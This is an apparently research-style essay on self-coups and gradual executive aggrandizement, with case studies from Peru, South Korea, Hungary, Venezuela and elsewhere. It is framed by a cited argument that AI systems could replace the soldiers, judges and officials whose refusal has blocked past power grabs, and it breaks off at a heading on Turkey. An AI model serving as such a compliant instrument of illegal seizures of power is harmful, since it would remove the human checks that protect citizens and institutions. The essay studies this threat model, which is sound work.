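# Self-coups and executive aggrandizement as precedents for AI-enabled power grabs

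## What self-coups and executive aggrandizement are, and how often they succeed

A self-coup is a rapid, illegal seizure of extra power by a leader who already holds office, usually by closing or coercing the legislature or the courts. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader reaches a similar end slowly by weakening the checks on executive power one at a time, mostly through legal channels. Both have depended on other people, such as soldiers to surround the parliament, judges to accept the new rules and officials to apply them, and any of these people may refuse. In April 2025 researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argued that AI systems could take over much of this work. Judging what would follow if AI replaced these helpers means starting with past attempts, which are surprisingly hard to count.

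### The terms

Most political scientists define a coup as an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting head of government. In a self-coup (in Spanish, *autogolpe*), the leader carries out the coup against the other branches of the state. The standard example is Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution.

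Democratic backsliding is a much wider idea. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) defines it as the state-led weakening or removal of any of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Monarchs, presidents and military officers can all bring it about, quickly or slowly. Executive aggrandizement is Bermeo's name for one form of backsliding. It differs from other forms in that each change is either put to some kind of vote or legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the voters.

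Hungary under Viktor Orbán is the usual example, but Ecuador under Rafael Correa shows the sequence more compactly. In 2007 Correa asked voters to approve elections for a constitutional assembly, and 82 percent agreed. He then persuaded the assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and take over legislating. Voters approved the new constitution with 64 percent in a plebiscite. New rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats followed, and in 2013 Correa's party won 73 percent of the seats in the legislature, while its nearest rival won less than 9 percent. Amending the constitution required only two-thirds, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. Correa was also popular, with good reason, since poverty and inequality had fallen steeply.

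Bermeo uses the term "executive coup" for a self-coup by a freely elected leader, but the Forethought researchers also use it for the end point of gradual backsliding.

### Bermeo's typology

Bermeo sorted backsliding into six forms and found that three blunt ones had become rarer since the Cold War: open-ended coups, executive coups and blatant election-day fraud. Open-ended coups, in which officers took power without promising to hand it back, were typical of the earlier period. The chance that a democracy would face any coup attempt fell to a thirty-year low after 1995 and, despite a small rise later, stayed well below its 1960s level. Bermeo counted five executive coups in the 1990s (in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

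Subtler methods took their place. In a promissory coup, the plotters oust an elected government, claim to be defending democracy and promise elections soon. Such coups made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards. But of the twelve that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012, only Lesotho's preceded a substantial improvement in political and civil rights. Strategic manipulation of elections, often accompanied by executive aggrandizement, also became more common. Incumbents pack the electoral commission or keep rivals off the ballot months before the vote, so observers have little to detect on polling day. According to Bermeo, donors had begun to cut aid after illegal ousters and monitors had begun to watch the count, so ambitious politicians moved to methods that drew less punishment.

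Bermeo's essay is nonetheless optimistic, and describes the current mix of backsliding as "more easily reversible than the past mix". One reason is that gradual change leaves some institutions standing, through which an opposition can fight back. Another is that democracies that broke down in recent decades spent less time as autocracies, and the autocracies were milder. But the data stop with breakdowns in the 2000s, and Bermeo left open whether the change in methods contributed to the improvement. The data also describe countries where democracy had plainly collapsed, and aggrandizement may never go that far.

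Ten years after Bermeo's essay, the leaders it discussed have had mixed outcomes. Correa did not run in 2017, and Ecuadorians voted to restore the term limit in 2018. Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal, who had curbed protest and filled a new upper house with his own appointees, lost the 2012 election. Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine lost power only after an uprising. In Venezuela, the opposition won a legislative supermajority in 2015, which Bermeo cited as a hopeful sign, but this did not dislodge the government. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still president of Turkey in July 2026. That month, *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), a report for the American democracy monitor Freedom House, noted that global freedom had declined for twenty consecutive years. Reversing aggrandizement seems to depend on elections staying competitive enough to matter, and aggrandizement largely consists of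 making them less competitive. Leaders also still attempt sudden self-coups. Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021, Peru's tried to shut down the legislature in 2022, and South Korea's tried to do the same in 2024.

### Three datasets and three different totals

Bermeo found six executive coups in democracies over more than two decades. Other researchers list hundreds of cases, mostly because they use different definitions. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, uses roughly the ordinary meaning of a self-coup. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, put elected leaders who erode democracy and dictators who escape the control of their own parties in a single category, which includes both Orbán and Xi Jinping. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, counts only cases in which leaders overstay their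 terms, and calls them autocoups.

| Dataset | Years | What the leader must do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | Grab power suddenly, illegally and in person | 147 self-coups |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | Significantly reduce the formal or informal constraints on his or her power, at any speed | 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries |
| Zhu | 1945–2023 | Stay, or try to stay, past the original time limit by extra-constitutional means | 83 autocoups in 63 countries |

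Even under the everyday definition, the number of self-coups is uncertain. Goldsmith drew on eight earlier datasets, found that they disagreed about where and when self-coups had happened, and left out another 90 possible cases that only partly met the criteria. Including half of those would raise the total by about 30 percent. In a trial analysis, Goldsmith also found that, after a self-coup, more economic aid was associated with a lower chance of competitive elections.

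Baturo and Tolstrup's definition of a takeover excludes failed attempts, because a leader who tries to loosen the constraints and fails has not reduced them. A list built on this definition is useful for studying how takeovers start and how long they last (they estimate both), but it cannot yield a success rate.

Zhu found that 64 of 83 autocoups succeeded, or 77 percent, compared with roughly half of ordinary coups. That rate depends heavily on which cases Zhu excluded. Of 279 cases from Baturo and Tolstrup's data, evidently one per leader, Zhu dropped 229 because the leader had gathered power without trying to stay in office longer. Fujimori's closing of Congress in 1992, the textbook self-coup, is included only because the 1993 constitution let Fujimori run again, and it is recorded as a change in the rules on re-election. Zhu also found 27 attempts in 1,642 country-years of presidential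 democracy but only one in 2,368 country-years of parliamentary democracy. Zhu attributes this gap to presidential systems concentrating power in one office. That may be right, but some of the gap must come from the coding rule, because few prime ministers have a term limit to break, and one who dismantled every other check would not be counted.

Leaders who abolished term limits succeeded in all ten attempts, and those who had themselves declared leader for life succeeded in all seven. The more modest step of permitting re-election worked in 26 of 37 attempts. (For refusing to accept an election defeat, Zhu's table shows three attempts and no successes, but the text mentions one success in four.) Zhu argues that the most flagrant moves succeed more often because only leaders who already control the courts, the legislature and the security forces try them. If so, the 77 percent success rate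 reflects the strength of the leaders who chose to try, and is not the chance that any given incumbent would succeed.

Zhu compared how long autocoup leaders and coup-installed leaders stayed in power, excluding anyone who lasted less than 180 days. Autocoup leaders stayed for another 9.4 years on average, compared with 6.6 years for coup-installed leaders. At least 41 of 60 autocoup leaders were still in office five years later. However, the difference in the risk of removal was no longer statistically significant once Zhu controlled for regime type and other conditions. Leaders in dominant-party regimes last longer regardless of how they gained or kept power.

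Another of Zhu's results gives some reason to doubt Bermeo's optimism. Scores on Polity, an index of democracy, dropped after an autocoup and were still down two years later, whereas after an ordinary coup they fell sharply but typically recovered within two years. I would not put too much weight on this contrast, because about 80 percent of ordinary coups took place outside democracies, where there was less democracy to lose, and two years is a short window.

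### Why ordinary coup data do not help

The widely used list of coups in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* does not provide a base rate for self-coups because it excludes them. Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by people inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive, and they count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for seven days. When they checked the entries in fourteen earlier datasets, they removed 52 self-coups because the leader had been the one acting. Their example is Khaled el-Azm, who became premier of Syria in 1962 by a parliamentary vote of confidence, dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. The finding that about half of coups succeed therefore applies only to attempts by people other than the sitting chief executive, and cannot be used to estimate how often self-coups succeed.

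The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is more inclusive. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026 and has a label for auto-coups. In one revision, Cline Center staff reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them. They label the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol both an auto-coup and a "dissident coup", an example of how poorly real events can fit the categories.

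### Term limits

The most routine way to escape a limit on power is to escape the one on time. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked at 234 occasions since 2000 on which a president's final term was due to expire, in 106 countries. They found sixty attempts to get round the limit. By their reckoning about a third of the incumbents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and about half did so outside the strongest democracies. (Sixty out of 234 is nearer a quarter; presumably some leaders had died or left before the date came.)

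None of these leaders simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because violations of term limits are easy to recognize. People can argue about whether a government that jails critics while professing free speech has broken the law, but a president who serves a third term under a two-term limit clearly has. An open breach gives the opposition a reason to mobilize, so even very powerful presidents change the rule first.

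| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the leader can control | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

As in Zhu's data, presidents who sought more succeeded more often. All sixteen amendments that abolished term limits passed, while eleven of the fifteen that would have added a term failed. Versteeg and colleagues draw the same inference, that weaker presidents ask for less.

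A third of the attempts failed, most of them because of broad popular resistance. In Burkina Faso in 2014, a coalition from across society mobilised to block the legislature's vote on an amendment, according to *Holding the Line*, from the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American democracy-support group. Courts rarely stopped an attempt. According to Versteeg and colleagues, only Colombia's Constitutional Court had ever done so, when it kept Álvaro Uribe from a third term, and courts had helped in 30 percent of the successful attempts. Courts may be more effective when they have public support. When President Macky Sall of Senegal tried to postpone the 2024 election, the constitutional court ruled against the delay, and NDI credits public opposition with strengthening the court's resolve.

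Later counts suggest that the practice has spread. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) lists 14 African countries whose leaders had stayed in office past two terms by evading term limits. It reports that compliance improved for fifteen years, then began to worsen in 2015. Grothe and Vaughan found that the current heads of state in at least 36 countries had altered the rules or benefited from such changes. In 2025, the presidents of El Salvador, Chad, Djibouti, Cameroon, Guinea-Bissau and Côte d'Ivoire cleared the way to stay in power longer. Both counts include only leaders who succeeded, so neither can be used to update the failure rate.

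### What the counts cannot show

The largest gap in the data is attempts that never happened. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because the press often misses them and because governments invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center records 281 conspiracies, but only those that came to light. A leader who sounds out the generals and gives up when they refuse will usually leave no trace. Versteeg and colleagues found one such case by luck. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay in office past the end of his term but never tried because he knew he would fail. They rightly did not code this as an attempt. Yet if the need for other people's cooperation restrains leaders, most of that restraint would occur in cases like this one, and every success rate above covers only leaders who expected to find enough help.

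Studies also define success differently. Powell and Thyne count seven days in power as success, whereas the term-limit researchers look at whether the president stayed beyond the original end of his term. Alpha Condé of Guinea had a new constitution adopted, won a third term in October 2020 and fell to a military coup in 2021. Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau obtained a court ruling that extended his mandate, and the army deposed him in November of the same year. Both men evaded their term limits but did not keep power for long. The distinction between a weak attempt and no attempt is equally unclear. Versteeg and colleagues explain in their main text why they do not count the 2012 talk of a third term for Cristina Fernández de Kirchner in Argentina as an attempt, but in a footnote they count her as the only woman among those who tried.

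Researchers also disagree about whether the scores behind many claims about backsliding are reliable. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that much of the evidence for a worldwide decline rests on the judgement of expert coders, who may have become more pessimistic as the news got worse. They turned to indicators that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, who work on the V-Dem democracy ratings, replied that such indicators cover only part of democracy and have biases of their own, and that their tests found little evidence of coders becoming more pessimistic. Their reply seems strong to me on aggrandizement in particular, because a leader can capture the courts and the press and still occasionally lose an election.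 Little and Meng's warning still applies to the results above that depend on coders' judgement, such as Zhu's finding on Polity scores and any decision that a leader has "significantly" reduced an informal constraint, but not to facts such as the date on which a parliament abolished a term limit.

Finally, only a handful of the cases come from rich, long-established democracies. One is Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election, which Zhu codes as an attempted autocoup. Over 85 percent of the presidents whom Grothe and Vaughan describe as seeking to prolong their rule govern states that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern states it rates Partly Free. In Zhu's data, each additional point on the Polity scale lowers the odds of an attempt by about 9 percent. Rich, long-established democracies account for too few cases to support a success rate of their own, and nothing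 in these datasets justifies applying the 77 percent figure to them.

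## Six sudden self-coups and the people whose obedience decided them

Counts of self-coups leave out leaders who never tried because they expected a refusal. Individual cases fill part of that gap, because trials, memoirs and testimony record whom a leader asked for help and what those people did. The table compares three attempts that succeeded with three that failed, but this even split results from how the cases were selected and doesn't indicate the odds of success. Goldsmith's list has 147 self-coups, so six well-documented cases can show where a refusal took effect but not how often people refuse.

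| Case | What the leader ordered | Who had to carry it out | Who refused or stalled | Time to a result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, December 1851 (Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte) | Dissolution of the National Assembly and arrest of its leaders | Paris garrison and police | About 220 deputies and the High Court, but no important commander | About three days in Paris, longer in the provinces | Plebiscite, then an empire that lasted until 1870 |
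| Peru, April 1992 (Alberto Fujimori) | Closure of Congress, suspension of the constitution, dismissal of judges | Army and police | Members of Congress; a group of officers seven months later | One night | New constitution in 1993; Fujimori ruled until 2000 |
| Russia, September–October 1993 (Boris Yeltsin) | Dissolution of parliament and new elections | Police, then the army and special forces | Constitutional Court and parliament; generals and special forces stalled | 13 days | Tanks shelled the parliament; new constitution in December |
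| Guatemala, May 1993 (Jorge Serrano) | Dissolution of Congress and the highest courts, election of a new assembly | Army, police and electoral tribunal | Constitutional Court, electoral tribunal and finally the army | Seven days | Serrano fled the country |
| Peru, December 2022 (Pedro Castillo) | Dissolution of Congress, a curfew and rule by decree | Army and police | Ministers, military and police commanders, his own police escort | About two hours | Congress removed him; police arrested him |
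| South Korea, December 2024 (Yoon Suk Yeol) | Martial law, a ban on parliamentary activity, removal of legislators from the chamber | Special forces, military counterintelligence and police | Legislators, field officers and ordinary soldiers | Six hours | The Constitutional Court removed him four months later; he is in prison |

### France, Peru and Russia: the attempts that succeeded

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, won the French presidency in 1848 with about three-quarters of the vote. The constitution barred a second consecutive term. In July 1851 most of the National Assembly voted to change this, but fell short of the three-quarters majority an amendment needed. Over the summer and autumn the president put men he could rely on in charge of the war ministry, the Paris garrison and the Paris police.

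The Assembly had one good chance to protect itself, a law its officers proposed in November that would have let the Assembly's president call out troops directly. The deputies rejected it 408 to 300. Much of the left opposed it because they feared the royalist majority more than they feared Bonaparte. Two weeks later, early on December 2, police arrested some eighty people, including the generals most likely to rally soldiers to the Assembly. About 220 deputies met in a district town hall and voted to depose Bonaparte, but soldiers marched them off to barracks. Troops killed a few hundred people in Paris on December 4. Later that month, with some thirty departments under martial law, 92 percent of voters endorsed the coup.

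Within months of the coup, Karl Marx explained it in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) by class interests rather than by who held command. He argued that property owners gave up parliamentary power because they feared the workers more than they feared a dictator, while smallholding peasants, too isolated to organize, looked to a strongman to represent them. He also pointed out that the president already controlled about half a million officials and as many soldiers.

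Fujimori's self-coup is the one that later leaders have had in mind. He had won the Peruvian presidency in 1990 as an outsider, and his party held only 32 of the 180 seats in the lower house. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) point out in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* that this made it hard to pass laws, but not impossible if he had been willing to build coalitions, which he was not. Congress resisted decrees that would have given him extraordinary powers against Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency that was then bombing Lima. On April 5, 1992, he closed Congress. He also suspended the constitution and dismissed senior judges.

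The armed forces ringed the congress building with tanks to keep legislators out, took control of the media and confined several opposition leaders to their homes. All the services signed a communiqué supporting a "Government of Emergency and National Reconstruction" (Jancuk, 2026, *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed*). Fujimori and his intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, had helped secure this unity by steering military promotions, and the army's commander, Nicolás Hermoza, owed them his job.

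Nobody with the means to stop Fujimori tried to do so on the night he closed Congress. Two weeks later, members of Congress swore in one of his vice presidents as president, but no military unit followed them. In November, some officers planned to arrest Fujimori and restore the constitution, but loyal officers found out and arrested them first. Polls after the closure found that roughly 80 percent of respondents approved of it, since many Peruvians despised Congress and the courts and wanted a harder war against Shining Path.

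Foreign governments had more influence than the domestic opposition. The United States suspended most aid, and the Organization of American States pressed for a return to elected government. Fujimori agreed to hold elections for a new congress, which would also write a constitution. Several of the largest parties boycotted the November 1992 vote, and his supporters won a majority. Voters narrowly approved the new constitution in a referendum in October 1993. Foreign pressure brought back a legislature, but one that Fujimori controlled. He won re-election in 1995 and fled the country in 2000 amid scandals over bribery and human rights.

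In Russia, the outcome was in doubt much longer. President Boris Yeltsin and the parliament had been fighting for more than a year over economic reform and over which of them governed. On September 21, 1993, Yeltsin signed Decree 1400, which dissolved the parliament and called elections for a new one. Under the constitution then in force, a president who tried to dissolve an elected legislature lost his powers. The Constitutional Court ruled against the decree the same night, and parliament swore in the vice president, Aleksandr Rutskoi, in Yeltsin's place. Yeltsin's defenders replied that the constitution was a heavily amended Soviet document and that voters had backed him in an April referendum.

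Both presidents then asked the army for support, and for almost two weeks most of the generals tried to stay out of it. Police surrounded the parliament building, and the authorities cut off its electricity and telephones. On October 3 supporters of the parliament broke through the cordon, seized the mayor's offices and attacked the main television center. Yeltsin went to the defense ministry in the middle of the night. By his own later account he found the generals reluctant, and the defense minister, Pavel Grachev, wanted a written order before using tanks. Yeltsin signed one. The tanks opened fire that morning, but the elite units Alpha and Vympel balked at storming the building, and Alpha's officers talked the people inside into surrendering. The official death toll was about 150. The attack on the television center probably did more to persuade the generals than any argument about the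 decree, and without it the army might have stayed neutral longer.

### Guatemala, Peru and South Korea: the attempts that failed

Jorge Serrano of Guatemala, who was facing a corruption investigation and feared impeachment, copied Fujimori on May 25, 1993. He announced that he was dissolving Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, and he told the electoral tribunal to organize a vote for a new assembly. The tribunal refused, and the Constitutional Court continued to act despite his announcement and declared the decree void.

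The army's high command went along with Serrano at first, so the judges had nobody to enforce their ruling, but that changed within a week. The United States suspended aid and threatened Guatemala's trade preferences, which alarmed exporters. Business leaders joined unions and civic groups in demanding a return to the constitution, and the court called on the security forces to enforce its ruling. On June 1 the army announced that Serrano was leaving office. His vice president tried to take over, but the court ruled him ineligible, and Congress chose Ramiro de León Carpio as president. De León Carpio was the human rights ombudsman and had escaped arrest on the first day of the coup.

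Pedro Castillo's attempt in Peru failed within hours. On December 7, 2022, a few hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew and governing by decree until a new assembly could write a constitution. Ministers began to resign almost at once. The armed forces and the police jointly stated that they would not support a breach of the constitution. Congress brought its vote forward and removed him by 101 votes to 6. Castillo set off for the Mexican embassy, but his own police escort drove him to a police station.

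In November 2025 a court sentenced Castillo to eleven years, five months and fifteen days in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion. The choice of charge has become the main problem on appeal. Peruvian law defines rebellion as rising up in arms, and nobody took up arms for Castillo. *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel* (Romero Calle, 2026) reported on November 8 that Supreme Court judges were likely to annul the conviction and order a new trial, because of doubts about when and why prosecutors had stopped investigating conspiracy. Ten days later the court had admitted the appeals but not yet heard them, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026). Castillo has been in custody since the day of the attempt.

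South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol came closer to succeeding than Castillo because soldiers deployed. He had been in conflict with an opposition-controlled National Assembly, and late on December 3, 2024 he declared martial law, the first time in 45 years that a South Korean president had done so. A proclamation banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly asks, so the outcome depended on whether legislators could reach the chamber.

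Police closed the gates of South Korea's National Assembly. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* describes how legislators, including the Speaker, climbed over the walls while citizens blocked military vehicles with their bodies and parliamentary staff barricaded the doors. Special forces broke windows to get in. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), Yoon ordered the army to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members had arrived to vote. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, later said that the defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had pressed him to send troops in, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-defense minister pressured troops to enter Assembly during martial law* (2024). The troops removed nobody. At about one in the morning, the 190 legislators present,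 out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied a few hours later.

His party's boycott defeated a first impeachment motion. A second passed on December 14, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office. The criminal cases are still going on:

- For insurrection, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026. It found that he had used troops and police to try to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable time", as ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026) relates. The appeal court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to Hong and Lee (2026), in a report for the Korean news agency Newsis.
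- A seven-year sentence is final. The Supreme Court upheld it in July 2026 for offenses that include bypassing the cabinet and using presidential guards to resist arrest, as Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reported.
- On December 4, 2026 an appeal court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). This one is for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law.

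Yoon denies that he ordered anyone to block the Assembly or drag out its members. In his final statement to the appeal court, he said he had meant martial law as a message to the public and had expected the Assembly to vote it down. The Constitutional Court had already rejected this defense because warning the public is not a lawful purpose of martial law and because he had gone well beyond declaring it by sending in soldiers and police.

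### Does the army decide?

Pion-Berlin and colleagues compared nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic and concluded that an attempt without military backing will fail. The armed forces supported the presidents who shut down another branch of government in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru (1992). The presidents of Indonesia, Ecuador and Gambia lacked that support and fell. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reason that a president who breaks the constitution cannot count on voluntary compliance and commands no force of his own, so he needs someone else to supply that force. They criticize the political scientist Gretchen Helmke's argument that presidents weigh the risk of punishment by the legislature or the courts, replying that a president with the army's support can ignore an impeachment.

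All six cases in the table fit this account, though it is easier to make them fit in hindsight. An observer would have considered the Guatemalan army loyal to Serrano on May 26, 1993, and the Russian army neutral in late September of that year. Both armies then changed position. The account is right that they decided the result, but it doesn't explain why they changed position, which the rival explanations help explain.

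Two of the nine cases also fit badly. In El Salvador in 2020, President Nayib Bukele walked into the legislature with soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan. Although he had the army's backing, he withdrew his threat a few days later, after the Supreme Court ruled against him. In Gambia, it took a military intervention by neighboring states to force Yahya Jammeh out, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

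Public approval predicts the six results about as well as the army's choice does. Fujimori was popular, Yeltsin had recently won a referendum, and Bonaparte had won the presidency by a landslide, although a plebiscite held after mass arrests is weak evidence of what voters thought beforehand. Yoon's approval rating was around 20 percent and Castillo's around 30. Six cases are too few to separate the two explanations, and both may be true, since officers have less to fear from obeying a popular president. But approval alone cannot explain the results, because Peru's Congress was even less popular than Castillo in 2022 and still removed him in an afternoon.

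A court ruling against a president gives officers a lawful reason to refuse his orders, but they still have to use it. In 1993 the constitutional courts of Russia and Guatemala both ruled promptly against the president. Yeltsin suspended the court and won, whereas Serrano lost. The Guatemalan judges had the support of the electoral tribunal, business leaders and the United States, while the main Western governments supported Yeltsin. Delury (2025), in *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, credits the legislature and the Constitutional Court with Yoon's defeat. That is right about Yoon's removal, which judges carried out without soldiers' help, but less convincing about the night he declared martial law. The court itself said in its verdict that the Assembly could vote quickly only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties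 passively.

Foreign pressure takes time to work. It had a week in Guatemala and months in Peru in 1992, but no time to affect Castillo's attempt and little to affect Yoon's. It also tends to work by influencing generals. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* cites reports that American pressure persuaded Brazil's commanders not to back Jair Bolsonaro's efforts to stay in power in 2022.

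Poor planning explains much of Castillo's failure, since he announced a seizure of power without having secured anyone to carry it out. It explains less of Yoon's. According to Global Security Review's *Six Hours of Crisis*, Yoon's government left broadcasters alone, imposed no curfew and kept the internet running. These omissions helped crowds to gather. But preparations had begun as early as October 2023, according to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*, and they included finding people who would cooperate. In March 2024 Yoon told three senior officials over dinner that he meant to declare martial law, according to the encyclopedia article *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*. The defense minister and the intelligence chief objected. The third official, Kim Yong-hyun, was then head of presidential security and had become defense minister by December. Yeltsin, by contrast, won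 even though he lost control of central Moscow for an evening.

Bonaparte and Fujimori succeeded by putting their own men in command. Yoon did the same, but some lower-ranking officers resisted his orders. Jancuk argues that self-coups usually fail because leaders overestimate their support among the military or party elites, not because of what citizens do. In Seoul, though, the defense minister was fully committed, and the crowd delayed junior officers and gave them a reason to hesitate. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* recounts that Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to bring legislators out of the Assembly building, told his troops to wait and not to cross the bridge leading to it. A lieutenant colonel testified that keeping order in the Assembly was not the army's job and that he was loyal to the organization and the country, not to a person, according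 to Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?*. Both men could keep their own soldiers from enforcing martial law, even though they could not have stopped Yoon from declaring it.

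## Taking power by law and by small steps in Germany, Venezuela, Hungary and Turkey

The outcomes of the six self-coups depended on whether officers obeyed. Leaders who take power through the law rely more on legislators, judges, voters and officials, who have more time to think and less reason to see any single step as decisive. Germany in 1933 is the best-known case, but it is unusual because the takeover took less than eight weeks.

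### Germany, 1933

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933. On February 27 an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag, the parliament building. The next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree under Article 48 of the constitution, which allowed the president to suspend basic rights when public order was in danger. Earlier governments had used Article 48 many times. This decree suspended personal liberty and the freedoms of speech, press and assembly, and let the central government take over the powers of the states. Police and Nazi auxiliaries arrested thousands of Communists, including members of parliament. Even so, the Nazis won only 44 percent of the vote in the March 5 election.

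Hitler then asked for an Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. Two-thirds of the deputies had to be present, and two-thirds of those present had to agree. On March 23 the Reichstag changed its rules to count deputies who stayed away without leave as present, so a boycott could not block the vote. It passed the act that day by 444 votes to 94. (Some histories give 441, apparently the provisional count read out in the chamber.) All the votes against came from the Social Democrats who attended, and storm troopers stood in the building during the vote. All 81 Communists were in custody, in hiding or abroad.

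The Catholic Centre Party supplied 72 of the 444 votes in favor, after Hitler promised to respect the churches and the courts. Those 444 votes were more than two-thirds of all 647 seats, so the act would have passed even if every Communist and Social Democrat had been there to oppose it. Because so many of them were missing, it would also have passed if the Centre had voted no, by 372 votes out of 538. It would have failed only if the Centre had opposed it in a full chamber. The arrests also influenced the Centre's vote, since its deputies knew what the police could now do.

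On April 7 the cabinet used its new power to issue a civil service law to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents. Ministries carried it out, largely by having officials fill in questionnaires about their ancestry and politics.

The Reichstag stayed open and its members voted their powers away, so this was not a self-coup in the usual sense. The act's legality is still doubtful because the upper house also had to approve it, and Hitler's government had already taken over several of the state governments that sent delegates there. The takeover doesn't fit Bermeo's gradual pattern either, because opposition members were in prison before the main vote. Later leaders also kept the legal forms, but they used far less force and took years.

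### Venezuela under Chávez

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the Venezuelan presidency in December 1998. His opponents controlled Congress, and the constitution had no procedure for electing an assembly to write a new one. In January 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that voters could authorize such an assembly in a referendum, and in April they did, with 88 percent in favor on a low turnout. Chávez's side designed the voting rules for the assembly election, and under those rules his supporters won more than nine-tenths of the seats, well above their share of the vote.

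The assembly declared an emergency in the judiciary and claimed the power to dismiss judges. A divided Supreme Court accepted this, and its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned in protest. By the end of the year, voters had approved a new constitution and the assembly had replaced the Supreme Court, whose earlier ruling had made the assembly possible.

In 2002 the new court defied Chávez by refusing to try officers accused of a brief coup against him. In May 2004 his narrow majority in the legislature enlarged the court from 20 judges to 32, and by December the majority had filled the new seats with sympathizers. The opposition then boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which left his supporters with every seat.

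Venezuelan voters refused to abolish presidential term limits in 2007. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) explains that Chávez won a second referendum in 2009 only after he offered to end the limits for all elected posts and campaigned hard among supporters who had stayed home the first time. The constitution barred him from resubmitting a rejected reform in the same term, but the enlarged court accepted the argument that the second proposal was an "amendment" and not a "reform".

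### Hungary and autocratic legalism

Viktor Orbán needed fewer helpers at the start. In 2010, after a financial crisis and years of anger at the previous government, his party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats. That was enough to amend the constitution without any other party or a referendum. Parliament removed the opposition's say in choosing constitutional judges, restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws, and added four judges to the court. In April 2011 it adopted a new constitution with only the votes of Fidesz and its allies.

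Parliament also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out well over 200 of them, including many court presidents. The Constitutional Court struck this down in 2012 and the European Union's court ruled it discriminatory, but few of the judges got their old positions back because the government had already filled most of the senior posts.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist and legal scholar at Princeton, calls this method autocratic legalism. An elected leader uses the electoral mandate, and changes to the law and the constitution, to remove the limits on executive power. Scheppele argued that the harm in Orbán's rules came from how they worked together. Almost every rule had a counterpart in some respectable democracy, so a critic who checked them one by one would find little to object to. Javier Corrales, a political scientist at Amherst College, had earlier applied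 the term to Venezuela, and his use of it also covered the selective failure to enforce laws against the government's friends.

Taking power by legal means still required many people. In Tóth and Hinsey, *Rebuilding a Constitutional Democracy*, the constitutional scholar Gábor Attila Tóth describes parliament under Orbán as "an automatic voting machine." Much of the other work was local. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, explains that rural districts could have as few as 30,000 voters and city districts up to 90,000, so rural votes counted for far more. Nearly all the village mayors were loyal to Fidesz, and they bought votes and threatened to withhold state benefits from people who might defect.

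### Turkey after the failed coup, and what purges cost

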